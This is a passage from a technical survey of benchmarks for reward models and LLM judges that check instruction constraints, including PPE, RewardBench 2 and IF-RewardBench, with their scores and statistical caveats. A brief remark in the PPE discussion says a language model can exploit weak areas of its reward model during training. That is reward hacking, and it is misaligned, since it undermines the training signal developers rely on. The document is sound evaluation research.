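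Nine models are too few to rule out a useful correlation, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The experiment also favoured mathematics, because the training prompts included 500 from MATH and none from IFEval. Most importantly, visitors voted on their own prompts, and probably few of those set a strict word limit or banned commas. Frick and colleagues measured only the votes, and a reward model that detects broken constraints might well produce a language model that breaks fewer of them without winning many more votes.

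The original RewardBench, another test of reward models, includes LLMBar pairs, and its scores correlated negatively with the ratings. The best predictor of the ratings was accuracy on PPE's own human votes. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to a reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area of its reward model during training. This is a reason to keep testing constraints even if the average score on them predicts little.

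### Later judges

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses PPE, with the same 2,555 prompts across the five sets. But later papers often lead with the average over all five, which can rise a lot without any progress on IFEval. For example, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports an average of 59.8% for a judge with 27 billion parameters, and 64.7% when a second model helps combine many of its verdicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares best-of-K curves on all five sets and finds that its reward model with eight billion parameters beats every other model tested.

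*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. The best reached 94.3% on the MATH pairs, up from 86% in 2024. When the judge's prompt included the correct answer, even the weakest judge got 90% right. A constraint such as "at most 40 words" has no single correct answer to include, because thousands of different responses would satisfy it.

Their results also give a rough idea of how small judges did on IFEval in 2025. Sun and colleagues report the PPE average for six judges with seven billion parameters, along with separate scores for MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. If the average gives the five sets equal weight, the judges averaged between 50% and 58% on the other two, IFEval and Python. The same judges scored between 67% and 89% on MATH. The one that scored 89% also had the highest average on IFEval and Python, at only 58%.

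This calculation can't separate IFEval from Python. Much stronger judges were also available by late 2026. Judges that can run code may do better too, since they can count words with a program. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a judge trained to use code scored 4.5 to 9.9 points higher than similar-sized judges on PPE as a whole.

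### Would an expert agree with the checker?

PPE's labels depend on Frick and colleagues' stated assumption that human experts would always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. This is reasonable for mathematics but less obviously so for IFEval. Suppose one response to the prompt about Raymond III is an excellent 296-word summary and another is a vague 305-word one. Only the vague one meets the 300-word minimum, but many historians would prefer the excellent one.

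Frick and colleagues don't report the most direct test, which would be to show experts pairs of passing and failing responses without the labels, but their human votes provide indirect evidence. Across the 15 judges, how often a judge agrees with voters on instruction-following prompts has a correlation of 0.76 with its accuracy on the MATH pairs, but only 0.02 with its accuracy on the IFEval pairs. Judges that are better at predicting what people like are therefore no better at predicting what the checker will pass.

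This doesn't prove that experts would overrule the checker, because the voters were ordinary visitors and a prompt can count as instruction-following without containing anything a program could check. But Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align", and give this as the reason the human votes predicted the ratings better than the checked answers did.

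The assumption is safer in PPE than it would be elsewhere, for two reasons. The first sentence of each prompt makes exact obedience the top priority, so an expert who took it seriously would have to reject the 296-word summary. Also, one model wrote both responses, so the failing one should be better in other respects only by chance, or because obeying the constraint made the passing one worse.

Even if the assumption is sometimes wrong, those exceptions can't explain scores this low. If experts preferred the failing response in 10% of pairs, a judge that always agreed with them would score 90%. For such a judge to score 58%, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, experts would have to disagree with the checker in 42% of pairs, despite having just read that following every instruction exactly was extremely important.

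## RewardBench 2: the same judges on constraints and on relevance

PPE tests whether judges notice broken constraints, but it has no off-topic responses for comparison. RewardBench 2 tests for both problems, with the same judges and best-of-4 format for each. Its Precise IF (instruction following) subset has 160 items about checkable constraints, and its Focus subset has 495 items about staying on topic. In the main results of the paper by Malik and colleagues, 25 judges picked the right response in an average of 41% of Precise IF items and 87% of Focus items.

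The paper came out in 2025, and Malik and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. The conference's website lists it as *RewardEval*.

The full benchmark has 1,865 items. The other four subsets cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, and questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, whereas PPE's checked sets use prompts from public benchmarks, which may be in a model's training data. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used benchmarks to rule out overlap.

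### Precise IF: four responses from one model

For each Precise IF item, Malik and colleagues took a real user's prompt and added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u". The constraints come from IFEval-OOD, a newer collection than the 25 kinds in IFEval. The researchers checked each match by hand because some constraints suit only some prompts. For example, a rule about variable names suits a coding question, and a demand to reply with just a), b), c) or d) suits a multiple-choice one.

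Five language models wrote the responses, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Malik and colleagues chose strong models because the constraints are hard to meet. Checkers then sorted the responses, and each item has one response that passes and three that fail.

A response to one of these prompts has to answer the user and obey the constraint, and Malik and colleagues point out that it isn't clear in advance which matters more. As with the bread pair, a judge might prefer a response that breaks the constraint because it is better in other ways. All four responses in an item come from the same model, so they should be about equally good otherwise, which leaves the constraint as the main reason to prefer one.

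Using one model also protects the test from a bias that Malik and colleagues found in reward models. They had reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model, or a close relative, higher than the other groups did. If an item mixed responses from several models, a reward model built on Llama might pick the response that follows the constraint just because Llama wrote it.

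This control fails if obeying the constraint spoils the response. One constraint required each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. "All bread can dry eventually" obeys it, but a whole paragraph like this would be nearly unreadable, and a sensible judge would reject it. Malik and colleagues saw a large loss of quality with the strictest word-level constraints, so they removed them. Some loss probably remains, because a writer who avoids the letter u can't use "you", "but" or "because".

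### Focus: responses to a rewritten prompt

Like LLMBar, Focus gets its rejected responses by having a language model slightly rewrite the user's prompt and then collecting responses to the rewritten version. For instance, "Why does bread go stale?" might become "How do I keep bread from going stale?" The chosen response is an ordinary response to the original prompt. The responses come from eight models, from small ones with seven or eight billion parameters up to GPT-4o.

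Labels in Focus depend only on which prompt a model received, so they require no checker or annotator. Malik and colleagues inspected the method by hand but did not inspect every item. If a rewritten prompt differed too little from the original, a "rejected" response could still answer the original prompt well.

### Scores in 2025

The table shows eight of the 25 judges.

| Judge | Type | Precise IF | Focus |
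|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 37.2% | 95.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 40.3% | 93.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | reward model | 45.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | prompted | 55.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted | 54.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted | 41.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted | 39.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 33.1% | 72.9% |

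Malik and colleagues prompted each language model in two ways, either to pick the best of the four responses or to rate each one separately from 1 to 10, and reported whichever worked better. If the right response tied for the highest rating, the judge got partial credit, such as half a point for a two-way tie.

All 25 judges did better on Focus than on Precise IF. The gap ranged from 31 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 58 for QRM-Gemma-2-27B. Since guessing scores 25% on both subsets, the chance-corrected scores for these two judges are:

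$$\text{QRM:}\quad \frac{0.372-0.25}{0.75} = 0.16 \;\text{(Precise IF)}, \qquad \frac{0.954-0.25}{0.75} = 0.94 \;\text{(Focus)}$$

$$\text{Gemini:}\quad \frac{0.553-0.25}{0.75} = 0.40 \;\text{(Precise IF)}, \qquad \frac{0.867-0.25}{0.75} = 0.82 \;\text{(Focus)}$$

So QRM was close to perfect on Focus but only a little better than guessing on Precise IF.

RewardBench 2 and PPE give roughly similar results for how well judges detect broken constraints. The average of 41% on RewardBench 2 is much lower than the 54% to 64% that PPE's judges scored on IFEval pairs, but most of that difference comes from having to choose among four responses instead of two. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, 41% on best-of-4 items corresponds to about 65% on pairs.

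With only 160 items, Precise IF scores are also imprecise. The standard error for a judge that scores 40% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{160}} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8 points either side. A score of 90% on Focus has a standard error of 1.3 points. Sampling error can't explain gaps of 31 to 58 points between the subsets, but it can easily explain why one reward model is ahead of another on Precise IF. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the only two judges that clearly stand out from the rest.

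Those two are prompted judges. The eight prompted judges did slightly better than the 17 reward models on Precise IF (44% against 40%) but worse on Focus (80% against 89%). Across all 25 judges, scores on the two subsets are only weakly correlated (0.24), although the noise in Precise IF would weaken any correlation.

High scores on Focus may also be partly specific to this benchmark. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7% overall on RewardBench 2, among the best for a reward model in 2025. The same model scores between 52% and 66% on five other measures. It agrees with only 52.3% of PPE's human votes, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

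### Scores in 2026

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested newer language models on RewardBench 2 with reasoning switched off. Each model rated every response on its own, from 1 to 10, either once or eight times, and the response with the highest average won. Lail and Markham also tried adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the judge to focus on whether the response met every explicit constraint (for Precise IF) or whether it stayed on topic and addressed the query (for Focus).

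| Judge | Precise IF | with added sentence | Focus | with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one rating | 34.0% | 32.1% | 70.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4, eight ratings | 44.7% | 48.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight ratings | 40.3% | 41.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one rating | 38.1% | 44.5% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight ratings | 52.9% | 59.6% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
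| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight ratings | 64.4% | 68.1% | 83.0% | 82.2% |

With a single rating per response, GPT-5.4 seems hardly better on Precise IF than GPT-4o was in 2025, but Lail and Markham count every tie for first place as an error, while Malik and colleagues gave partial credit. When GPT-5.4 gave eight ratings per response instead of one, the share of ties across all benchmark items fell from about a fifth to 4.5%, and its score on Precise IF rose by almost 11 points. So some of the errors with a single rating come from the coarse scale, since a judge might slightly prefer the response that follows the constraint and still rate both it and a rival 8 out of 10.

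The added sentence also helps show whether judges overlook violations or notice them but give them too little weight. The standard prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, so it mentions what Focus tests but not what Precise IF tests. If judges noticed violations but undervalued them, a direct instruction to look at the constraints should help a lot.

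The added sentence helped a little. Scores on Precise IF rose in five of the six comparisons, and the average change across all six was 3.3 points. Each score has a margin of error of seven to eight points, so any single change could be noise, but a large effect would have shown up. GPT-4 had gained far more on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs from being told to put the instruction first. The smaller gain here suggests that judges miss most of the violations in Precise IF, though a judge could also read the added sentence and still be swayed by the other qualities on the list.

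Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest on Precise IF, with 68.1%, even though it is smaller and cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lail and Markham don't explain why. Haiku's chance-corrected scores are 0.57 on Precise IF and 0.76 on Focus, a much smaller gap than any judge had in 2025.

Other recent judges still score much lower on Precise IF than on Focus. Xu and colleagues list 54.4% on Precise IF and 96.8% on Focus for LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a specialised judge, and 61.9% and 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 46.9% and 83.1% in the original results. In *Poolwise* (2026), the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 49% and 96%, and an older Skywork model scores 41% and 94%. *Poolwise* describes these figures as pairwise accuracy, but the older model's figures match its best-of-4 scores in the original results, so both models' figures appear to be on that scale.

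The newer Skywork scores may be unreliable. Land and Bikel tested a sister model built on Llama on items from several preference benchmarks that their method had flagged as probably mislabelled. It agreed with the official answer on 78% of them, compared with 38% for other reward models. They suggest that the model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but they couldn't check because the training data isn't public.

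The best judges have improved much more on Precise IF than on Focus, where they had less room to improve. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which publishes individual responses from 188 judges, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

### Harder constraints or harder mistakes?

The two subsets' scores don't by themselves show that judges find constraints much harder than relevance, because the rejected responses have different origins. Those in Precise IF contain natural mistakes, made when a model tried to follow the constraint and failed. The mistakes in Focus are induced, meaning that the researchers caused them on purpose, by taking a model's good answer to a different prompt.

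When Malik and colleagues built their Factuality subset, they tried filling it with ordinary errors, with errors from models told to make subtle mistakes, and with a mixture of both. Reward models had the most trouble with the ordinary errors, which they take as a sign that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. If the same is true of relevance, a score of 95% on Focus overstates how well a judge would notice a response that drifted off topic by itself.

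This would be hard to fix by collecting natural off-topic responses, because strong models presumably rarely answer the wrong question three times out of four. Natural failures to follow constraints are much more common.

The rejected responses in the Math subset are natural errors, ordinary wrong solutions that Malik and colleagues checked by hand. The 25 judges averaged 66% on Math, and each scored higher there than on Precise IF, so natural errors aren't necessarily as hard to detect as the ones in Precise IF. However, Math tests neither relevance nor constraints, so its scores don't show how judges would do on natural off-topic responses.

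LLMBar is smaller and older but offers a closer comparison. Its Constraint and Neighbor sets both lack natural failures, because whoever wrote the rejected responses had not seen the final prompt. GPT-4 still did far worse on Constraint than on Neighbor. This is the best evidence so far that constraints really are harder to judge, at least for 2023 models.

Another difference between Precise IF and Focus seems less important. Precise IF takes all four responses from one model, while most of the other subsets mix models. Malik and colleagues tried both arrangements for Factuality and found no clear difference in difficulty. Scores on the different versions also had correlations above 0.85, so the choice hardly changed which reward models did well.

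The other is the quality of the labels. Land and Bikel flagged 21% of the Precise IF items they analysed as probably mislabelled, compared with 10% of the Focus items. If a perfect judge disagreed with the official answer on every flagged item, it would score 79% on Precise IF and 90% on Focus, a gap of 11 points. The average gap in 2025 was 45 points.

The remaining gap may depend on how much of the response reveals the problem. If a response explains how to store bread instead of why it goes stale, almost every sentence shows that it answers the wrong question. If a response should avoid the letter u, a single "but" in 300 words breaks the constraint. Some constraint violations are easier to spot than that, and some off-topic responses are harder to spot, so the size of the gap depends on which items the researchers chose.

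A fairer comparison would induce both kinds of failure. For example, researchers could change "at most 40 words" to "at most 60 words", have a model respond to the changed prompt, and use its response as a rejected one if it exceeded 40 words. Judges would then compare responses that each followed a slightly different instruction well, whether the change was to the constraint or to the topic.

### What training data changed

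Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models using two collections of preference data. The results show how easily each score changes. The Tülu collection has about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged. The Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs from existing datasets, which its creators selected to produce reward models that score highly on existing benchmarks.

The table compares the best reward model from each collection for five starting models. The three versions of Tülu 3 come from successive stages of its training.

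| Starting model | Precise IF, Tülu data | Precise IF, Skywork data | Focus, Tülu data | Focus, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 35.6% | 37.5% | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 33.1% | 39.4% | 72.3% | 89.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | 35.0% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 31.9% | 31.9% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.0% | 38.1% | 76.2% | 92.3% |

With the Skywork data, the Focus score was higher for all five starting models, by 15 points on average. The Precise IF score was higher for three, the same for one and lower for one, with an average difference of one point. Combining both collections worked somewhat better for Precise IF. Over six starting models, the combination scored 5 points higher than the Tülu data alone, but much of that came from a 12.5-point gain for Qwen.

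One possible explanation is that the Skywork data teaches a reward model to recognise answers to a switched question, which is the trick behind Focus. The original RewardBench contains LLMBar pairs, so a dataset selected for high scores on existing benchmarks could well favour examples that help with such answers. Malik and colleagues didn't test this. If it's correct, the high Focus scores of many reward models partly reflect practice on similar items.

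Changing the training settings made little difference to Precise IF either. Across 15 runs that varied the data, starting model, learning rate and number of training epochs, Focus scores ranged from 55% to 94%, while Precise IF scores ranged from 31% to 42%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Chance alone would produce about that much spread if all 15 reward models were equally good at judging constraints.

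The starting model may matter more. With the combined data, reward models that started from the base versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B both scored 36.2% on Precise IF, while those that started from the versions trained to follow instructions both scored 44.4%. The 8-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors, but it appeared in both model families. On Focus, the same change added 7.5 points for Llama and less than one for Qwen.

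The reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 41.9% on Precise IF and 86.5% on Focus, both slightly below the scores of the model built on the 8B version. The 70B model did better on the benchmark as a whole.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they further trained their two Qwen3 judges on preferences from Chatbot Arena. The training halved the larger judge's error rate on Focus, from 20% to 10%, but raised its Precise IF score only from 30.3% to 34.8%. The smaller judge's Precise IF score rose by about the same amount, to 35.0%. Chatbot Arena users probably don't set many strict formal constraints, so a judge may learn little about such constraints from their votes.

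### Picking the best of 16 responses

Precise IF would be more useful to developers if it predicted how well a reward model picks responses that follow instructions in practice. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models. An early version of Tülu 3 8B generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including IFEval. Each reward model then picked the response it rated highest for each prompt, and the researchers scored these picks as if they were Tülu's only answers.

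RewardBench 2 used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that the reward model had little left to decide.

A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 predicted its average result in this experiment well, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was lower for two tasks, IFEval and PopQA (a test of factual questions). Malik and colleagues note that results on IFEval also correlate less with results on the other tasks, so the ability to pick responses that follow instructions seems fairly separate from the other abilities tested. PPE's results also suggest this, since accuracy on its IFEval pairs barely correlated with agreement with human voters.

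Focus predicted these results less well than most other subsets did. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven tasks directly measures the ability Focus tests, which they still consider valuable.

The noise in Precise IF also limits what it can predict. Sampling error could account for up to half of the variance in Precise IF scores among the 25 judges in the main results. A developer who chose a reward model that scored 42% over one that scored 38% would be relying mostly on luck.

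Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same early version of Tülu 3 8B with RLHF. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Among reward models that shared its family and used similar training prompts, those with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50% to 69% all raised its average to around 60. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark, between 69% and 73%, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model itself.

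## IF-RewardBench: people label seven kinds of constraint

PPE's IFEval pairs and Precise IF rely on checkers, so they contain only constraints a program can decide. Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench (March 2026) partly to include other kinds. Real users also set a tone or assign a role. Some requirements come from earlier in a conversation, or from a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. The earlier tests include almost none of these requirements.

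Wen and colleagues also object to scoring a judge only on whether it finds the best response, as pair and best-of-4 items do. The order of the other responses matters in a common kind of reinforcement learning, where a model writes a group of responses to each prompt and training strengthens or weakens each one according to how its score compares with the rest of the group. PPE's best-of-K curves partly meet this objection, since they depend on how a judge orders all 32 responses. But each PPE response either passes or fails, so the judge has only two levels of quality to put in order.

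IF-RewardBench also objects to labels that a program or a language model produces without human verification. Such labels may inherit the model's biases or reward differences unrelated to following the instruction. This objection doesn't apply to LLMBar, where people inspected the pairs one by one.

### From 24,600 instructions to 842

Wen and colleagues started with about 24,600 instructions in English and Chinese. These came from 14 public benchmarks, from real users, and from the model DeepSeek-R1, which added constraints to simple requests. Language models scored the instructions for quality and complexity, and people then removed any that were ambiguous, impossible for a language model or too specialised. After further selection, 842 remained. Of these, 393 are single-turn, 202 continue a longer conversation and 247 have a system prompt.

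A language model split each instruction into a checklist of constraints, unless the instruction's source already had one, and people corrected the result. The checklists average 5.4 items. They include the basic task as well as any requirements about form, so the checklist for the bread prompt would have "explain why bread goes stale" as a separate item.

The constraints fall into seven categories.

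| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Numerical | a poem of 15 lines, an article of at most 1,000 words |
| Format | the whole response in JSON |
| Content | a required or forbidden keyword, no anecdotes |
| Linguistic | one paragraph in German and the next in Chinese |
| Style | magical realism, a first-person narrator |
| Situation | a reply from Churchill near the end of the Second World War |
| Action | outline a novel's plot, refuse questions about religion |

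A constraint's category doesn't reliably show whether a program can check it. Including a keyword is a Content constraint, although a program can easily check for one. Writing ten titles of at most eight words each is a numerical constraint, but a program may struggle to find the titles in the response. Constraints can also depend on one another. One instruction asks for a description of a painting, written in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

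For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses. The models range from ones with eight billion parameters to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in PPE and Precise IF, the responses to an instruction should be similar in style because they come from a single model. About a quarter of the instructions (218) came from benchmarks that supplied a checker for each constraint, and scripts labelled the responses to these. Two students labelled each of the other responses. A third person reviewed every response on which the students disagreed and about a third of the rest.

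### When one response counts as better

Each label is a yes or no for one constraint. To turn these labels into preferences, Wen and colleagues use a strict rule. Let j be 1 if a response meets constraint k and 0 if it doesn't. Response v is better than response u only if

$$j_{vk} \ge j_{uk} \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \text{and} \qquad j_{vk} > j_{uk} \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

In other words, v must be at least as good on every constraint and better on one. The next example uses the bread prompt again, without the bullet points. Responses A, B and C are unchanged, and D is a 60-word explanation that never mentions starch.

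| Response | Explains staleness | At most 40 words | Includes "starch" | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| D | yes | no | no | 1 |

The rule gives four preferences: A over each of the others, and B over D. C meets more constraints than D, but the rule gives no preference between them because only D explains why bread goes stale. It also gives none between B and C. A checker for the word limit and the keyword would label C better than both B and D. Under the rule, nobody has to decide whether answering the question matters more than keeping to 40 words.

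Two annotators then reviewed every preference, and Wen and colleagues kept only those that both considered correct and unambiguous. This left 9,145 preferences, or 71.2% of the total, among 6,011 responses. Some of the discarded preferences involved a constraint that both responses broke to different degrees. If the limit is 40 words, for example, responses of 41 and 400 words are equally bad under the rule, but a reader would consider the 400-word response worse.

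The annotators also discarded pairs whose responses differed a lot in style or writing quality, especially if the worse response was better written. Zeng and colleagues had looked for pairs with a better-written worse response for LLMBar, because better writing can mislead a judge. In IF-RewardBench, a judge that chooses the response that breaks a constraint has probably overlooked the violation. Choosing the longer response wouldn't help a judge, since the better response is longer in 49% of pairs.

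At this stage the annotators agreed with 95% of the final labels (a kappa of 0.87). This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because they could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them.

### Judges compared with people

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges, all models from 2025 or earlier. In one test, a prompted judge uses the checklist to decide which constraints a single response meets, and the response's score is the share it meets. In the other, the judge compares whole responses two at a time without the checklist, and the results give each response an Elo rating, as in chess. Reward models took only this second test.

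The measure of success is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, adjusted for ties. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. The table also shows the F1 score for each verdict, which macro-F1 averages.

| Judge | F1, constraint met | F1, constraint violated | Ranking with checklist | Ranking of whole responses |
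|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
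| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | – | 0.133 |

If there were no ties, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.609 would mean that it ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, and the human score of 0.755 would mean 88%. The human score comes from people who didn't help make the labels. They didn't reproduce the labels exactly, so their score is a more realistic target for a judge than 1.

F1 for met constraints differs little between judges. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as met would score about 0.85, the same as Qwen3-32B. F1 for violated constraints varies much more. A judge that marked every constraint as violated would score about 0.4, and several open models scored lower than that.

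These figures help show whether judges overlook violations or notice them but give them too little weight, a question Precise IF left partly open. With a checklist, no competing response can sway the judge, but most judges still handled violations badly. Wen and colleagues conclude that weak detection of violations is the main bottleneck, and the Precise IF results with an added sentence in the prompt also suggest this.

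None of the eight dedicated reward models ranked responses well. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 0.133. It beats GLM-4.6 by 64% to 51% on Precise IF, but scores about half as high as GLM-4.6 on IF-RewardBench. This fits Land and Bikel's suspicion that Skywork's training data was too close to existing benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that reward models see few system prompts or long conversations in training.

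A small judge trained on checklists might do much better. *IF-CRITIC* (2025), an earlier paper by much of the same group, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that evaluates one response against a list of constraints. The model had a higher average F1 than Gemini 3 Pro on that paper's benchmarks, but it was not among the 22 judges in IF-RewardBench.

### Numbers and formats, style and situation

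Wen and colleagues compare categories using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing. A judge that always chooses the more common verdict can get high accuracy but not a high coefficient.

Judges generally did better on Numerical and Format constraints than on Style and Situation constraints. Part of the reason must be that style is subjective. But people judged the same constraints, and the gap between people and judges was widest for Style and Situation, so noisy labels can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues suggest that these constraints require an understanding of social context and may not suit a yes-or-no judgment.

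This result is compatible with the one from RewardBench 2, where judges found checkable constraints much harder than relevance. Wen and colleagues found that judges are better at one kind of constraint than another, but both kinds may still be harder than noticing an off-topic response. Following constraints on style and situation, like the cheerful tone in the bread example, is different from answering the question. The categories closest to semantic adherence are Action, which includes carrying out the basic task, and Content, which includes the topic. Wen and colleagues single out neither when discussing their results.

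The advantage on Numerical constraints might be slightly understated. The judges' prompt allowed a length within 10% of a target such as "200 words", but the annotators' guidelines contain no such allowance and require them to fail a response for any omission or error. A judge that correctly followed its prompt on a 190-word response could therefore disagree with the label.

Judges did worse when an instruction gave several tasks to do in sequence, or made one requirement depend on a condition, than when it only listed requirements. They also did worse with longer checklists and in conversations of four or more turns.

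Judges also ranked responses from stronger models less accurately, probably because those responses are better and differ less from one another. This is a problem for anyone training a strong model, since its eight attempts at a prompt may all look good.

### What the checklist adds

Every prompted judge ranked responses better by using a checklist than by comparing whole responses. GLM-4.6, for example, scored 0.422 with a checklist and 0.270 without one. The gain depends heavily on the type of instruction.

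| Judge and method | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, checklist | 0.561 | 0.599 | 0.555 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole responses | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5 mini, checklist | 0.523 | 0.510 | 0.523 |
| GPT-5 mini, whole responses | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| GLM-4.6, checklist | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
| GLM-4.6, whole responses | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 |

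On single-turn instructions, the checklist made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini, apparently because strong judges can find the constraints in a single message by themselves. They can't reliably work out which constraints still apply after several turns, or when the system prompt and the user disagree. With the checklist they don't have to, because people have already removed the expired constraints from it.

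Conflicts between the system prompt and the user explain a surprising amount of the difference. Fifty of the 247 instructions with a system prompt come from IHEval, a benchmark that includes many such conflicts. In one, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and requests at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The response that obeys the system prompt ranks higher in the gold label, but GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.6 both chose the one that obeyed the user. Over all 50 instructions, GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474, so they mostly ranked the responses in reverse.

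Wen and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise which instructions take priority. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it instructs the judge to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions better" and doesn't say that the system prompt takes priority. A judge that followed this wording literally would make the same choices.

Without the IHEval instructions, most of the apparent difficulty of system prompts disappears. If every instruction counts equally, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would each score about 0.38 on the remaining 197, and Gemini 3 Flash would score about 0.57. GLM-4.6's score would be slightly above its score on single-turn instructions. Its average over the three types would rise from 0.27 to about 0.33, still well below its score with the checklist.

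The checklists in this experiment are also better than most developers could afford, because people corrected each one. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to get a similar benefit without human correction. Their judge has a fixed library of general checklists, grading rules and code checkers, and opens the ones it needs for each prompt. They report that this judge consistently beats ordinary prompted judges on several benchmarks.

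Most of the checklist's benefit to GLM-4.6 depended on the model reasoning about each item before giving its verdict. When Wen and colleagues switched off its reasoning, its checklist score fell from 0.422 to 0.284, while its whole-response score fell only from 0.270 to 0.253. Qwen3-32B's checklist score fell much less, from 0.285 to 0.253. A majority vote over five attempts raised GLM-4.6's checklist score to 0.484, but more votes didn't raise it further.

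The judges went through the whole checklist in one pass, which takes less compute than a separate call for every constraint but may be less accurate. *RubricEval*, which tests judges on 3,486 single criteria, found that judges did better when they judged one criterion at a time than a full list at once.

However, the way its items were chosen and labelled probably favours separate verdicts and so exaggerates this advantage. Four judges first went through complete checklists, and the test kept only the criteria they disagreed on. For the easier subset, the gold label was the verdict the same four agreed on when they judged each criterion separately.

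Its harder subset does support IF-RewardBench's ranking of the judges. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% there, Gemini 3 Flash 79.9%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 59.2%. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was also one of the two models that decided the labels for this subset.

### Difficulty and best-of-8 results

When Wen and colleagues scored several benchmarks as pairs, IF-RewardBench was the hardest. They describe LLMBar and RewardBench 2's constraint items (Precise IF) as approaching saturation, but in their detailed results this is true of Precise IF only for the best judges. The table's Precise IF figures appear to be best-of-4 accuracy, since weak judges score around 30%. The other two columns are accuracy on pairs.

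| Judge | LLMBar, adversarial | Precise IF | RewardAgent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8% | 51.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 38.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 33.1% | 57.7% |

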